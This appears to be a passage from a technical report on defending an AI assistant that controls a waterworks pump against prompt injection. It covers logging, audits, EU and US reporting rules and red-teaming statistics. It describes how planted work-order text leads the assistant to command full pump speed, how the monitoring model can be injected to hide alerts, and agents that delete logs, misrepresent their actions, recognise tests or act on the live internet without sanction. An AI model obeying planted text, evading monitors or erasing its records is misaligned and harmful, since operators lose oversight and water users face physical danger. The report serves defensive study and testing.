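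Tools can also do things that the agent's log doesn't record, because the log contains only the call and the reply. At a site that uses Ignition, for example, a script the utility wrote to set the pump speed might also change an alarm limit. If the reply was only "done", the agent's log would contain no trace of the new limit, and the utility would find it only in the SCADA system's own record of changes.

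A language model used to read the logs can also be injected. A full log contains the contractor's passage word for word, so the monitoring model reads the same text that misled the assistant. A successful injection could make it report that nothing unusual happened. Even if the monitor has no tools, this can leave operators worse off than having no monitor, because they may rely on the absence of alerts.

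Anthropic keeps text planted in tool results from reaching its check by giving the check only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It also withholds the agent's own explanations, which might lead the check to a bad decision. The check therefore has no information about sources. A utility could restore most of that information by having ordinary software supply each record's author and trust label without the text. An injected instruction could then reach the check only through a field such as a tool argument, which the gateway can restrict to known names and numbers.

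### Protecting the record and acting on alerts

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of what it did. The guide from ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. In an ordinary patching request, a malicious insider also asks it to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. The guide recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. In the example log, all the entries are written by the application, the gateway and the plant's own systems rather than by the assistant.

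*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends storage that accepts new entries but no changes, and a chain of hashes. Each entry's hash covers the previous entry's hash as well as its own content:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the function that computes the hash. If someone changes line 4, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An intruder who controls the whole file could recompute the chain, so the utility should regularly copy the latest hash to a system the intruder cannot reach. The chain shows that nobody has altered an entry since the last copy, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it.

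The log also needs protection from unauthorised readers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a complete log may include personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target. At a waterworks, it would also include every manual and network description the assistant had read. Redacting passwords and restricting access reduce the risk, but redaction may remove something an investigator later needs.

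The best way to check a log that looks legitimate is to compare it with independent sources. The PLC's record is one such source. CISA recommends collecting network logs for AI systems and tracking what data leaves, by device and identity. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tested a general-purpose model on traffic in Modbus, a common industrial protocol. The model sorted the traffic into normal and critical about as well as conventional detectors trained for the purpose, and gave a short reason each time. The study proposes it as an aid for human reviewers. Modbus traffic is mostly numbers, with far less free text than a work order, so an attacker has little room to insert instructions. But a command for full speed is also valid traffic, and a detector that ignores the tank level may well classify it as normal.

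When people would respond too slowly, software can act on the alert. ASD's ACSC recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Anthropic's coding agent stops and consults the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A plant might set a stricter threshold for write commands, since even one unexplained command to a pump is cause for concern.

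Suspending the assistant at 10:00:09 would prevent further commands, but the pump would still go to full speed, so the gateway must also restore the last setpoint an operator chose. If it does so within a minute, the tank level rises by at most about one percentage point. Reversing a breaker command is harder, because closing the breaker without knowing why it opened could endanger people working on the line, so an operator should make that decision.

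With 200 tool calls a day and Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate, automatic suspension would wrongly remove the assistant's write access a little less than once a day. Anyone who could plant text could also trigger suspensions deliberately by planting crude instructions meant to be caught. Automatic suspension is therefore workable only if the utility's staff still know how to run the pump without the assistant.

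## What audits can establish

An audit examines what happened in an incident, or whether the utility's controls exist and work. It takes place after an incident or at regular intervals, whereas monitoring is meant to catch an attack in time. Auditors have days or weeks to interview people, ask suppliers for records and repeat experiments. They should ideally be independent of both the team that runs the assistant and the company that sold it, since either might prefer to blame the contractor.

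### Reconstructing an incident

Suppose the interlock has stopped the pump and the utility wants to know why. An investigator works backwards from the harmful action. The gateway recorded a call for full speed at 10:00:08, and the PLC recorded the change two seconds later. These two separate records agree, so they are good evidence of what happened to the pump.

The investigator then looks for the text that prompted the call. It could be anywhere in the model's context at that moment, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the engineer's question, the four work orders and any notes from memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* notes that an ordinary log may show that an agent fetched a page and later used a tool, but not whether the call's details came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. Here the engineer asked only for a list, and one work order calls for full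 speed, so the contractor's report seems the most likely source.

The next step is to find out how the text got into the report. The work-order system shows that contractor-17's account submitted the report, but not who was using the account. Login times, the contractor's own copy of the report and an interview may help to establish whether the contractor added the text deliberately, pasted it unknowingly from another document, or had their password stolen.

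The investigator also has to find other sessions that read the same text. A hash search of the logs finds only exact copies, so the investigator should also search for the record number and similar wording. The search should include the assistant's memory and its summaries, which staff may have pasted elsewhere. Some of those sessions may contain false advice but no commands.

ASD's ACSC recommends Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method of looking for an incident's causes across the whole system. Investigators using it at the waterworks would ask why the gateway required no approval and why the model did not receive the author's name with each work order. The utility can correct both, but it can do little about the model's tendency to follow planted text.

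### Tracing an action to a passage

When several texts could have prompted an action, an investigator can test each one by removing it. If C is the context and s is the suspected passage, then

effect of s = P(action | C) − P(action | C without s)

Here P is the probability that the model takes the action after reading that context. Suppose the model requests full speed in 30 of 50 replays with the contractor's passage and in none of 50 without it. The estimated effect is 60 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the passage contributed to the request. But if two work orders can each trigger the request on their own, removing only one may change little.

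An attacker can also split an instruction across several records. *PromptLocate* (2025) tested this on a system that summarises product reviews, spreading the injected text over three consecutive reviews. One attack method changed the summary for 30.0% of products, and another for 56.7%. The paper's detection tool then tried to identify the contaminated reviews, each of which can be linked to a user. If a utility used such a tool on work orders, a false alarm could lead it to accuse an honest contractor.

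Testing every passage separately is slow when the context is long. *TracLLM* (2025) and *AttnTrace* (2025) propose faster ways to find the texts responsible for an output. *AttnTrace* uses the model's attention weights, which a utility that rents a commercial model may not be able to get. One of its tests planted three malicious texts in the memory of a healthcare agent that retrieved 50 texts. Both tools start from an output that someone knows or suspects is wrong, so they cannot help with an attack nobody has noticed.

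Other tools work from the log of a run. On short, artificial test runs, Pinjari and Saint-Germain's detector identified the exact step at which planted text entered for 94.9% of delayed attacks and 98.6% of partial hijacks, in which the agent recovers after one or two harmful steps. When the detector was wrong, it had usually misread the whole run, so checking the neighbouring steps would not help.

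*AgentTracer* (2026) tries to recover the full sequence of malicious tool calls while leaving out legitimate calls made in between. This is difficult when the malicious calls share no data. For example, an agent with more tools than the example assistant might raise an alarm limit and then speed up the pump, and nothing in the second call would refer to the first. *AgentTracer* links such calls through the attacker's apparent intention. It assumes that the attacker cannot alter the logs, and it does not cover attacks that lead to no tool call, such as false advice to an operator.

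Developers may also need to know which line of an application's code let the injected text in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an incident in which an AI research assistant produced a report with false information. The log ruled out both invention by the model and manipulated web pages, leaving a poisoned document collection as the remaining explanation. But it did not record individual function calls, and 1,518 of them could have been the entry point. Checking them by hand would have taken hours.

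Their tool, Origin, groups parts of the code by the kind of source they handle, such as stored documents or the web, so an analyst can search only the relevant group. It led to the correct call in all eight test incidents, across five applications. The analyst can then name the poisoned file if the log recorded it, or tell the developers where to add a log entry. But Cai and colleagues designed Origin for applications whose code fixes the order of steps. The example assistant chooses its own next step, so their study does not cover it.

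### Why replays and explanations can mislead

A replay may not reproduce the harmful action even if the investigator has the right passage. ASD's ACSC warns that apparently identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the context or changes in the agent's surroundings. If the model follows the contractor's passage in 5% of runs, there is about a 36% chance that none of 20 replays will reproduce the harmful call. The investigator would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of reproducing it at least once.

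The replays should use the same model version, system prompt and tool descriptions as the original session. They should also use the recorded tool replies, because a live reading from a tank that is now nearly empty could change the model's output. The write tool must be a dummy, or a replay could start the pump again. If a supplier hosts the model, the supplier may have replaced the original version, so the utility should agree with them in advance how long old versions will remain available.

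Asking the assistant why it changed the speed is a poor substitute for checking the tool log. Its answer is another prediction from text, and if the investigator asks in the same session, that text still includes the contractor's passage. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) explains that a tool log can establish what the agent submitted and what the tool returned, while an explanation establishes only what the agent said. If the explanation cites a source as "in-3", the investigator must still be able to match that label to a particular record.

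An agent's explanation of its actions can suggest where to look, and *AgentTracer* uses agents' recorded reasoning this way. But ASD's ACSC notes that an agent may misrepresent its actions. Researchers are developing tools to make models' decisions easier to understand, though CISA calls it an open question whether these would be adequate for OT. CISA also warns that the difficulty of tracing AI decisions can complicate regulatory audits.

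### What a periodic audit should check

A utility should check that its records are complete before an incident occurs. CISA recommends regular audits and an inventory of AI components and anything that depends on them. The checks below apply this advice, and similar advice from ASD's ACSC, to the waterworks.

| Check | What the auditor does | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges granted and used | Compares the tools the assistant could call over 90 days with those it did call | A write tool that nobody needed |
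| Standing approvals | Lists each one, who granted it and when it expires | Permanent approval for writes |
| Connected tools | Compares the approved list and versions with what is running | An unknown connector or a changed tool description |
| Completeness of logs | Matches every setpoint change at the PLC with a gateway call or an operator's entry | A change that no other record explains |
| Response to a test attack | Places a harmless test instruction in a work order without warning the monitoring staff | No alert, or one that nobody read |

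Unused privileges matter because planted text can get the assistant to use any tool it has, even one engineers rarely need. Standing approvals deserve the same attention, because one allowed the write in veganmosfet's first demonstration.

ASD's ACSC recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents and having staff regularly compare it with the agents that are running. Any agent missing from the registry should have no access. An auditor can check this by trying to connect an unregistered test agent to the gateway.

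The log check should cover every setpoint change if possible, since software can do the matching and a sample could easily miss a single bad command. An unexplained change might mean that a log failed or that an intruder reached the PLC another way. The test attack checks people as well as software, so the auditor should record how long someone took to act on the alert. A single successful test provides little evidence about other attacks, so utilities also need wider attack exercises.

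CISA allows operators to rely on proof that a supplier has done its own audits. This can save a small utility a lot of work, but the supplier's audits do not cover what the utility has added, such as its own scripts for Ignition's connector. ASD's ACSC also recommends regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges.

### Logging and reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems, which under Annex III include safety components used in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically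 Generated Logs* sets out the matching duty for the provider, usually the supplier.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to support purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. A pump assistant's log might therefore satisfy the Act without including the text the model read, which an investigator would need to trace an injection. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough if planted text goes unnoticed for longer.

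These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems. The original date was 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes. Systems in service before the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A privately owned utility that installs an assistant in 2026 might never be subject to the logging rules if it makes no significant design changes.

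The same regulation changes the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used only for non-safety aspects of matters such as automation, convenience or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that only lists work orders would probably fall outside the definition. One that controls the pump is harder to classify. The interlock protects against an overflow, but the wrong pump speed could empty the tank and leave a hospital without water, so a cautious provider would treat the assistant as high-risk.

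The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission's draft guide to these reports, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes the definition, which includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, providers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only two days for such a disruption.

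Infrastructure companies may be exempt from most incident reporting under the EU AI Act. According to *Article 73 reporting of serious incidents*, if the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under EU law, it must report only violations of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins give NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive for essential services, as an example. The exemption depends on the provider's duties, so a software supplier outside NIS2 might still have to report an incident at a customer's waterworks. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the reporting guidance as a draft after the July changes.

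Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that, before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect the later evaluation of causes. Somebody at a plant may need to disconnect the assistant immediately, so the utility should have a way to do this that preserves the assistant's context, memory and settings.

### US electricity rules and the ETSI standard

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power system, which is mainly large power stations and high-voltage transmission. Its standard CIP-007 requires operators of the more important control systems to log events such as logins, failed access attempts and malicious code, and generally to keep the logs for 90 days. An agent that logs in normally and then sends a permitted command to a breaker would leave an ordinary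 login record, and the standard's minimum list of what to log does not include the text that prompted the command.

Another NERC standard, CIP-008, requires operators to report an attack within one hour of determining that it has compromised or disrupted a covered system, and to report an attempted compromise by the end of the next calendar day. NERC's standards do not apply to waterworks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 covers many more sectors, but it is aimed at substantial incidents. It provides for reports within 72 hours, under a rule that CISA has to issue.

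The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI as TS 104 223, and later as the European standard EN 304 223. They require system operators to log system and user actions to support compliance, incident investigations and fixing vulnerabilities. This is closer to what an investigator needs, but the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. CISA also cautions that current international AI standards are broadly designed for IT rather than operational technology (OT).

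### An attack that causes no outage

Suppose an operator notices the pump speeding up and slows it before the alarm sounds. The attack succeeded, but nobody lost water and nothing broke, so it would not meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Article 26 could still apply once its duties begin, if the assistant counts as high-risk. It requires a deployer with reason to think the system may present a risk to health or safety to inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use, even if no harm has occurred.

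NIS2 is broader in one respect, because it counts an incident as significant if it could have caused severe disruption. An injected command that reached the pump might qualify. If the gateway had refused the command, the event would more likely be a near miss, which companies may report voluntarily. False advice that an operator ignored would probably also go unreported.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has separately required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a covered product (TechInformed, *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*). It is unclear how this applies to prompt injection. The connector in veganmosfet's first demonstration had no bug, and a manufacturer could argue that the weakness belongs to the model or to the way the customer combined the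 parts.

The utility must also recognise an attack before it can report it. If the operator who slows the pump assumes that a colleague entered the wrong speed, the incident may be recorded only as a note in the shift log. The periodic audit, which matches setpoint changes with their sources, could reveal the attack months later, but only if the utility still has the logs.

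## What red-teaming can find and what it cannot prove

An audit can find only attacks that somebody has already tried. In red-teaming, a utility authorises testers to attack its system so that it can find weaknesses before an outsider uses them. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the system is secure, because another tester may think of a different attack.

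### An exercise from start to finish

At the example utility, the exercise should start with the water supply rather than the model. Engineers list the outcomes they want to avoid, such as an interlock trip, an empty tank, a pump worn out by constant speed changes, or false advice during an alarm. They set a measurable limit for each physical outcome, such as a tank level below 30%, to prevent disputes about whether an attack succeeded.

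The testers then map every source of text that can reach the model, and who can write to each one. Because the design documents may leave some sources out, a tester can place a different harmless marker in each source, use the assistant normally for a few days, and search its logged inputs for the markers. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that help to run computer networks, plants text in tickets, alerts, device logs, access requests, extracts from written procedures and chat messages. A utility has most of these, so the list is a useful checklist. Each scenario also gives the assistant enough information to do something useful and safe, so testers can tell whether it resisted the injection or just refuses everything.

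The first attacks run on a copy of the assistant connected to a simulated tank. The copy needs the same model version, system prompt, tools and gateway settings as the original. The tank itself needs only one equation:

change in level per minute = (speed − 50) / 50

Speed is in percent and level in percentage points. The testers should also run the copy with no planted text, because an assistant that sometimes changes the speed by mistake would otherwise inflate the attack success rate.

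Testers then try the attacks that worked on the simulator against real hardware outside production, such as a spare PLC and gateway wired to the simulated tank. This shows whether the PLC's limits on speed and rate of change work as the engineers intended. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a test bench of this kind with four commercial PLCs and four simulated processes. They used language models to carry out attacks rather than planting text to mislead them, so the results concern AI-assisted hacking. Their way of measuring success also suits tests of prompt injection.

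In 137 of Zhou and colleagues' 240 runs, the PLC accepted a write to a value that the process used, but the attacker sustained the intended physical effect in only 75 runs. Counting every accepted write as a success would have nearly doubled the number of successes. Zhou and colleagues scored every run from network, controller and process records, and ignored the model's account of its progress. The utility could record each stage of its own test attacks in the same way.

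| How far the attack got | Evidence | Where to look for a fix |
|---|---|---|
| The model read the planted text | Logged input | Who can write to the source |
| The model requested a speed change | Tool call | Model, system prompt, source labels |
| The gateway forwarded it | Gateway log | Permissions and approvals |
| The PLC changed the setpoint | PLC record | Limits on speed and rate of change |
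| The level crossed a limit | Simulated tank, recorded separately | Alarm and interlock |
| Nobody responded in time | Time of the first alert and first action | Monitoring and training |

One person on each shift must know when the attacks will come, but the rest of the monitoring staff should not. The testers compare the time of the first useful response with the state of the tank at that moment. An alert after 12 minutes comes three minutes before the ordinary level alarm, which may be too little time for an operator who must first find out what the alert means.

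After each fix, the testers replay the attacks that worked and then look for new ones aimed at the fix itself. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, shows why the new attacks matter. Xia simulated an electricity network with many solar installations, where a gate checked that each proposed increase in solar output would keep the voltage within limits. Attacks written for one version of the gate exploited its use of the solar units' reported output, which an attacker could falsify. Changing the gate to use the operator's own commands closed that route, but attacks adapted to the new gate still got 20% of unsafe requests through.

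### Why the live plant comes last

A red-team attack that succeeds on a live pump causes the harm that testing is meant to prevent. Even an attack that the interlock stops would interrupt the supply, and the test would rely on a last line of defence working. Operators would also have to tell real alarms from those caused by the test.

Time is another obstacle. The example tank takes 20 minutes to fill from 70% to the interlock at full speed, so 300 runs would take 100 hours, not counting the time to bring the level back down. A simulator can shorten the wait to seconds, leaving the model's response time as the main delay.

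Agents can also act outside a test. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its cyber security evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. Willison quotes its technical paper as reporting 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. None succeeded, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. Those agents had hacking tasks and no safety filters, so a maintenance assistant is less likely to do the same. Even so, a simple precaution is to give the test network no route to the plant.

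Some faults, such as a forgotten account with write access, appear only on the real system. Testers can look for those later with harmless instructions, or on a pump that is already out of service.

### Fixed benchmarks, automated attackers and human experts

A fixed benchmark runs the same attacks on every system. AgentDojo, published in 2024, established the usual design, in which each scenario gives an agent an ordinary task and includes planted text that directs it towards a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. Inspect Evals includes a version of AgentDojo that anyone can run on a new model with a few commands. A utility could build a small benchmark from its own work orders and run it after every update to check quickly whether the update had made the system more vulnerable to these attacks. But a model that passes may still fail against attacks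 that the benchmark doesn't include.

Automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red adapt to each target and can outperform human contestants, but they can be expensive to develop. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) notes that testing an attacking agent on a single scenario usually takes several rounds of interaction with the target, which makes a large search over possible designs too expensive.

An automated attacker may also try only some kinds of attack. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that robustness is a worst-case property, so a test that omits a whole technique can overstate it, however well the test adapts within the techniques it includes. This can happen even when many attacks succeed. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which a larger set of attacks could be the same attack repeated, and training on more of them left agents easier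 to hijack. A red team should therefore report how many different weaknesses it found as well as how many attack texts worked.

Human experts are slower, but they can try attacks that nobody programmed. Someone who knows waterworks might see that the interlock only prevents the tank from overfilling, and try to drain it. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven specialists spent 144 hours attacking agents that performed banking tasks, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, and 386 worked against at least one model. That is about $52 per success, although many of the 386 may be variations on one idea.

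Success rates for human and automated attacks are not always comparable. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran alongside their automated tests, a human attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's task, a condition the automated attacks did not have to meet. It makes sense for a utility to record whether the agent finished the task, because an engineer who asks for a list of open jobs and gets a proper one has little reason to suspect an attack.

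### What the public tests found

A red-teaming result can depend heavily on which attacks the testers use. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. American and British testers then developed new attacks on some of the benchmark's office tasks and measured them on office tasks they had set aside, where the best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three settings, which they were not designed for.

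CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25. As in Anthropic's coding test, some tasks were much harder for the attacker than others. An average can hide this, as well as a task that rarely succeeds but would do great damage.

Public competitions bring more people and ideas to red-teaming. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every type of behaviour tested. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For forbidden actions, which matter most when a model controls a pump, the rates were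 36.8% and 4.2%.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single query broke between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly 100% for most models. A beginner can copy these attacks, but the rates are weak evidence of how often a beginner's own attacks would succeed, because the selected attacks had already worked.

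A later Gray Swan competition focused on indirect injection and on attacks that leave no trace in the agent's answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the competition, each model's successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the contestants showed little sign of running out of attacks.

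Attacks that beat strong models were the most likely to work on other models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A utility that can run only a small test should therefore look for attacks that have beaten strong models.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as the risk in actual use. Contestants could see the conversation, knew exactly which action they needed, and did not spread their efforts evenly over the models. But each attack had only one turn, so the competition did not measure gradual persuasion. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes more narrowly that such contests help buyers compare models, because the models differed sharply.

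*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, most recently in August. It also describes a three-week public bounty for indirect injections against agents as companies sell them. This is a better guide for buyers than a test of the model alone because it includes the surrounding software. In October, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform for agents with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

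A government test from July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), compared fixed and adaptive attacks. The testers used a separate set of scenarios to choose the best of 31 public attacks for each model, malicious task and type of document. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. It did less well against an automated attacker that tailored its text to each model. It held out for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones, a difference that a buyer could not have seen from the public attacks alone.

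### Tests set in industrial control

Few public tests involve industrial control, and nearly all of those that do are simulations. They also measure different things, so their rates cannot be ranked.

| Test | Setting | What the test counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Text simulation of a nuclear control room | Loss of a critical safety function | 8.7% to 12.1% of replayed sessions, depending on the model |
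| Habdank | Simulated lunar habitat | Life support off; deaths | 90 of 720 runs with a shutdown; 35 with the whole crew dead |
| *SiLR* | Simulated energy control | Attack success or a worse physical state | 0 of 60 runs |
| Xia | Simulated grid with solar power | Unsafe requests approved | 3.1% to 95% under one false-data attack, depending on the gate |

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses five copies of one language model as the operators of a simulated nuclear plant, each with its own role and authority. The attacker sends up to ten messages, posing as an outsider, a colleague, a supplier or another AI system. The simulator shows whether the plant has lost one of six critical safety functions, so no one has to judge whether an answer sounds dangerous.

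The four models failed at similar overall rates but had different weaknesses. Of 149 attack sessions, 50 beat at least one model, and none beat all four. Requiring four different models to agree could offer some protection, but Lee and colleagues caution that these results are a best case, since an attacker who knew about the arrangement could adapt to it. Their simulator is also too abstract to show how a real reactor would behave.

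The same study shows why a safeguard should be tested with the model it will be used with. In one set-up, adding a safety adviser, itself a language model, cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8% to 1.4%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in every role, the rate rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. Each figure comes from only 72 sessions, so the increase for Claude could be chance, but the adviser plainly did not protect it as well as it protected GPT-5.4 mini.

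Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, tested whether text attached to truthful telemetry could lead an agent to switch off life support. The agent could watch the air deteriorate and restore the equipment at any time. It restored the equipment at least once in 45 of the 90 runs with a shutdown, and in 26 of those 45 it then switched it off again. A test that recorded only the first command would have missed the restorations and the repeat shutdowns. The attacks were the most effective of many that Habdank tried, mostly on one family of models, so the rates do not describe a typical attack.

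The zero in *SiLR* (2026) comes from a system that checks each proposed action against the live simulator before allowing it. *TwinGridShield* (2026) uses a similar check on a small model of a power grid, and its guarantee covers only the quantities in that model. Xia notes that TwinGridShield's record of no unsafe actions confirms only that the system follows its own rule. When the recorded line capacities were 20% too high, it accepted 30% of unsafe actions. A waterworks gateway that relied on a wrong tank level would have the same problem.

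Xia also used language models as the agents proposing changes. An injected note and errors in the network records led the models to approve unsafe requests, but an independent gate then blocked nearly all of them. Of these studies, this is the closest to the example utility because it combines planted text, a proposed command and a physical limit in one test.

More tests may follow, because the US Department of Energy's office for energy security, CESER, has built two testbeds with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Mjölnir, which CESER (2026) announced in April, lets utilities and suppliers attack their own AI models and compare the results. Stormbreaker, which CESER (2026) announced in July, is for language models and agents in operational technology. Its users can change one part of a system at a time, such as the prompt or the tools, or make a task harder until the model fails. The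 announcements include no test results. So far, no public test appears to have shown planted text leading an assistant to send a command to a real PLC.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose the testers try 300 attacks on the pump and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. With p = 1% it is 4.9%. A true rate above about 1% would therefore produce a clean result less than one time in 20, and the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. For n attempts without a success, the upper bound is

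p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% |

If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%. To meet the IEC 61508 benchmark for ordinary controls, an assistant that reads one planted text a day would have to obey one less than once in 11 years. To show that, the utility would need roughly the 12,000 tests in the last row of the table. Few utilities will run that many, and they would have to start again after the next update.

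The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. *SiLR* reports a range of 0 to 6% for its 60 runs, slightly wider than the table's because it uses a two-sided interval. But those runs consist of four attack configurations in each of three scenarios, with every combination repeated five times. If repeating a combination always gave the same result, the 60 runs would contain only 12 independent results, and the formula would give a bound of 22%. The right bound probably lies between the two, since models behave partly at random. Testers who want a tight bound should vary the texts and situations before adding repetitions.

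Even a perfect set of 300 independent attempts covers only attacks drawn in the same way, such as at random from a library of texts, but an attacker does not pick at random. If one text in 1,000 works on the assistant every time, there is a 74% chance that 300 random texts will all fail. An attacker who tries texts on a copy of the system until they find one that works can then use it on the real system with 100% success.

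No sample size solves this problem, because nobody can list attacks that haven't been invented yet. Testers can instead measure effort, for example by recording how many attempts or hours a skilled attacker needs to succeed once. CAISI similarly tracked how an automated attacker's best result improved with each new candidate. The utility can then compare designs by how much effort each takes to break, though a better attacker will need less.

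A change to the system can also make an old red-teaming result worthless. In one part of Habdank's study, a model obeyed a text in every trial when the system prompt described the text's channel as the agent's own commission, and refused it in every trial when the prompt called the same channel a peer message. An engineer who meant only to tidy the example assistant's prompt might therefore change how it responds to an attack. A new model may be safer overall but fail in cases where the old one did not, and a new tool lets any successful attack do more.

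### What a utility gains from the exercise

Supporters of red-teaming can accept all of this and still recommend it, because a single working attack can justify a simple fix without any statistics. If a test shows that planted text can operate the pump through a standing approval that nobody needs, an administrator can remove the approval in minutes. A demonstration may also persuade a manager who has ignored a written warning, especially if it shows the simulated level rising while the assistant reports that everything is normal.

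A red-team exercise also tests the staff. They may find that the alert went to an office that closes at five, or that nobody on the night shift knew how to disconnect the assistant. These findings are useful even if every attack on the model fails, because the same staff would have to respond to other incidents, such as a stolen password.

Red-teaming results are probably most useful for comparing designs. When two designs face the same attacks, some of the uncertainty about those attacks affects both equally. Xia gave two gates the same four meter readings. One fed them into its overall estimate of the grid's state, and the other used them to check the voltage directly at the places a request would affect. When both were set to reject the same share of safe requests, the first approved 32% of the unsafe ones and the second approved 8%. An engineer could use that difference to choose between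 the designs, even without trusting either percentage to hold on a real grid.

Comparisons can still mislead when the attacks suit one design better than the other. Lee and colleagues found that when each model faced freshly generated attacks, GPT-5.4 mini lost 23.7% of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 37.5%. On the 149 replayed sessions, Claude lost four fewer than GPT-5.4 mini. The two sets of attacks were different, and four sessions is a small margin, but a buyer who looked at only one set could have chosen either model, depending on the set.

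### False assurance

The main objection to red-teaming is that people will take a clean report as permission. A utility might give the assistant a write tool because testers found nothing, when it would have kept the tool switched off without a test. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou argues that fixed benchmarks in particular create a false sense of security because their attacks do not adapt. He has a stake in this criticism because he works on public competitions, Gray Swan's rival method, but CAISI's results support him.

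The people involved may also prefer a clean report, because a supplier that pays for the test has a product to sell and a project team has a deadline. They can narrow the scope without lying, for instance by excluding email or by testing only the newest model when the product passes some requests to an older one. A model might recognise the test and behave better in it than it would at a plant. Habdank found that Grok 4.7 called its surroundings a simulation before the attack in 75% of runs, compared with 7% for Grok 4.6, but Grok 4.7 still cut life support in all six runs in which the attack came through a trusted channel.

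Independent testers should know how the defences work and have time to adapt their attacks to them. They should develop attacks on one set of tasks and measure them on another, as CAISI did, so that the reported success rate does not come from tasks they have already practised on. Their report should list the sources, tools and versions they tested, the number of different attacks, the attempts that nearly succeeded, and the changes that would make the results out of date. "No attack succeeded" is much less useful than "no attack reached the PLC in 300 attempts through work orders, and we did not test manuals".

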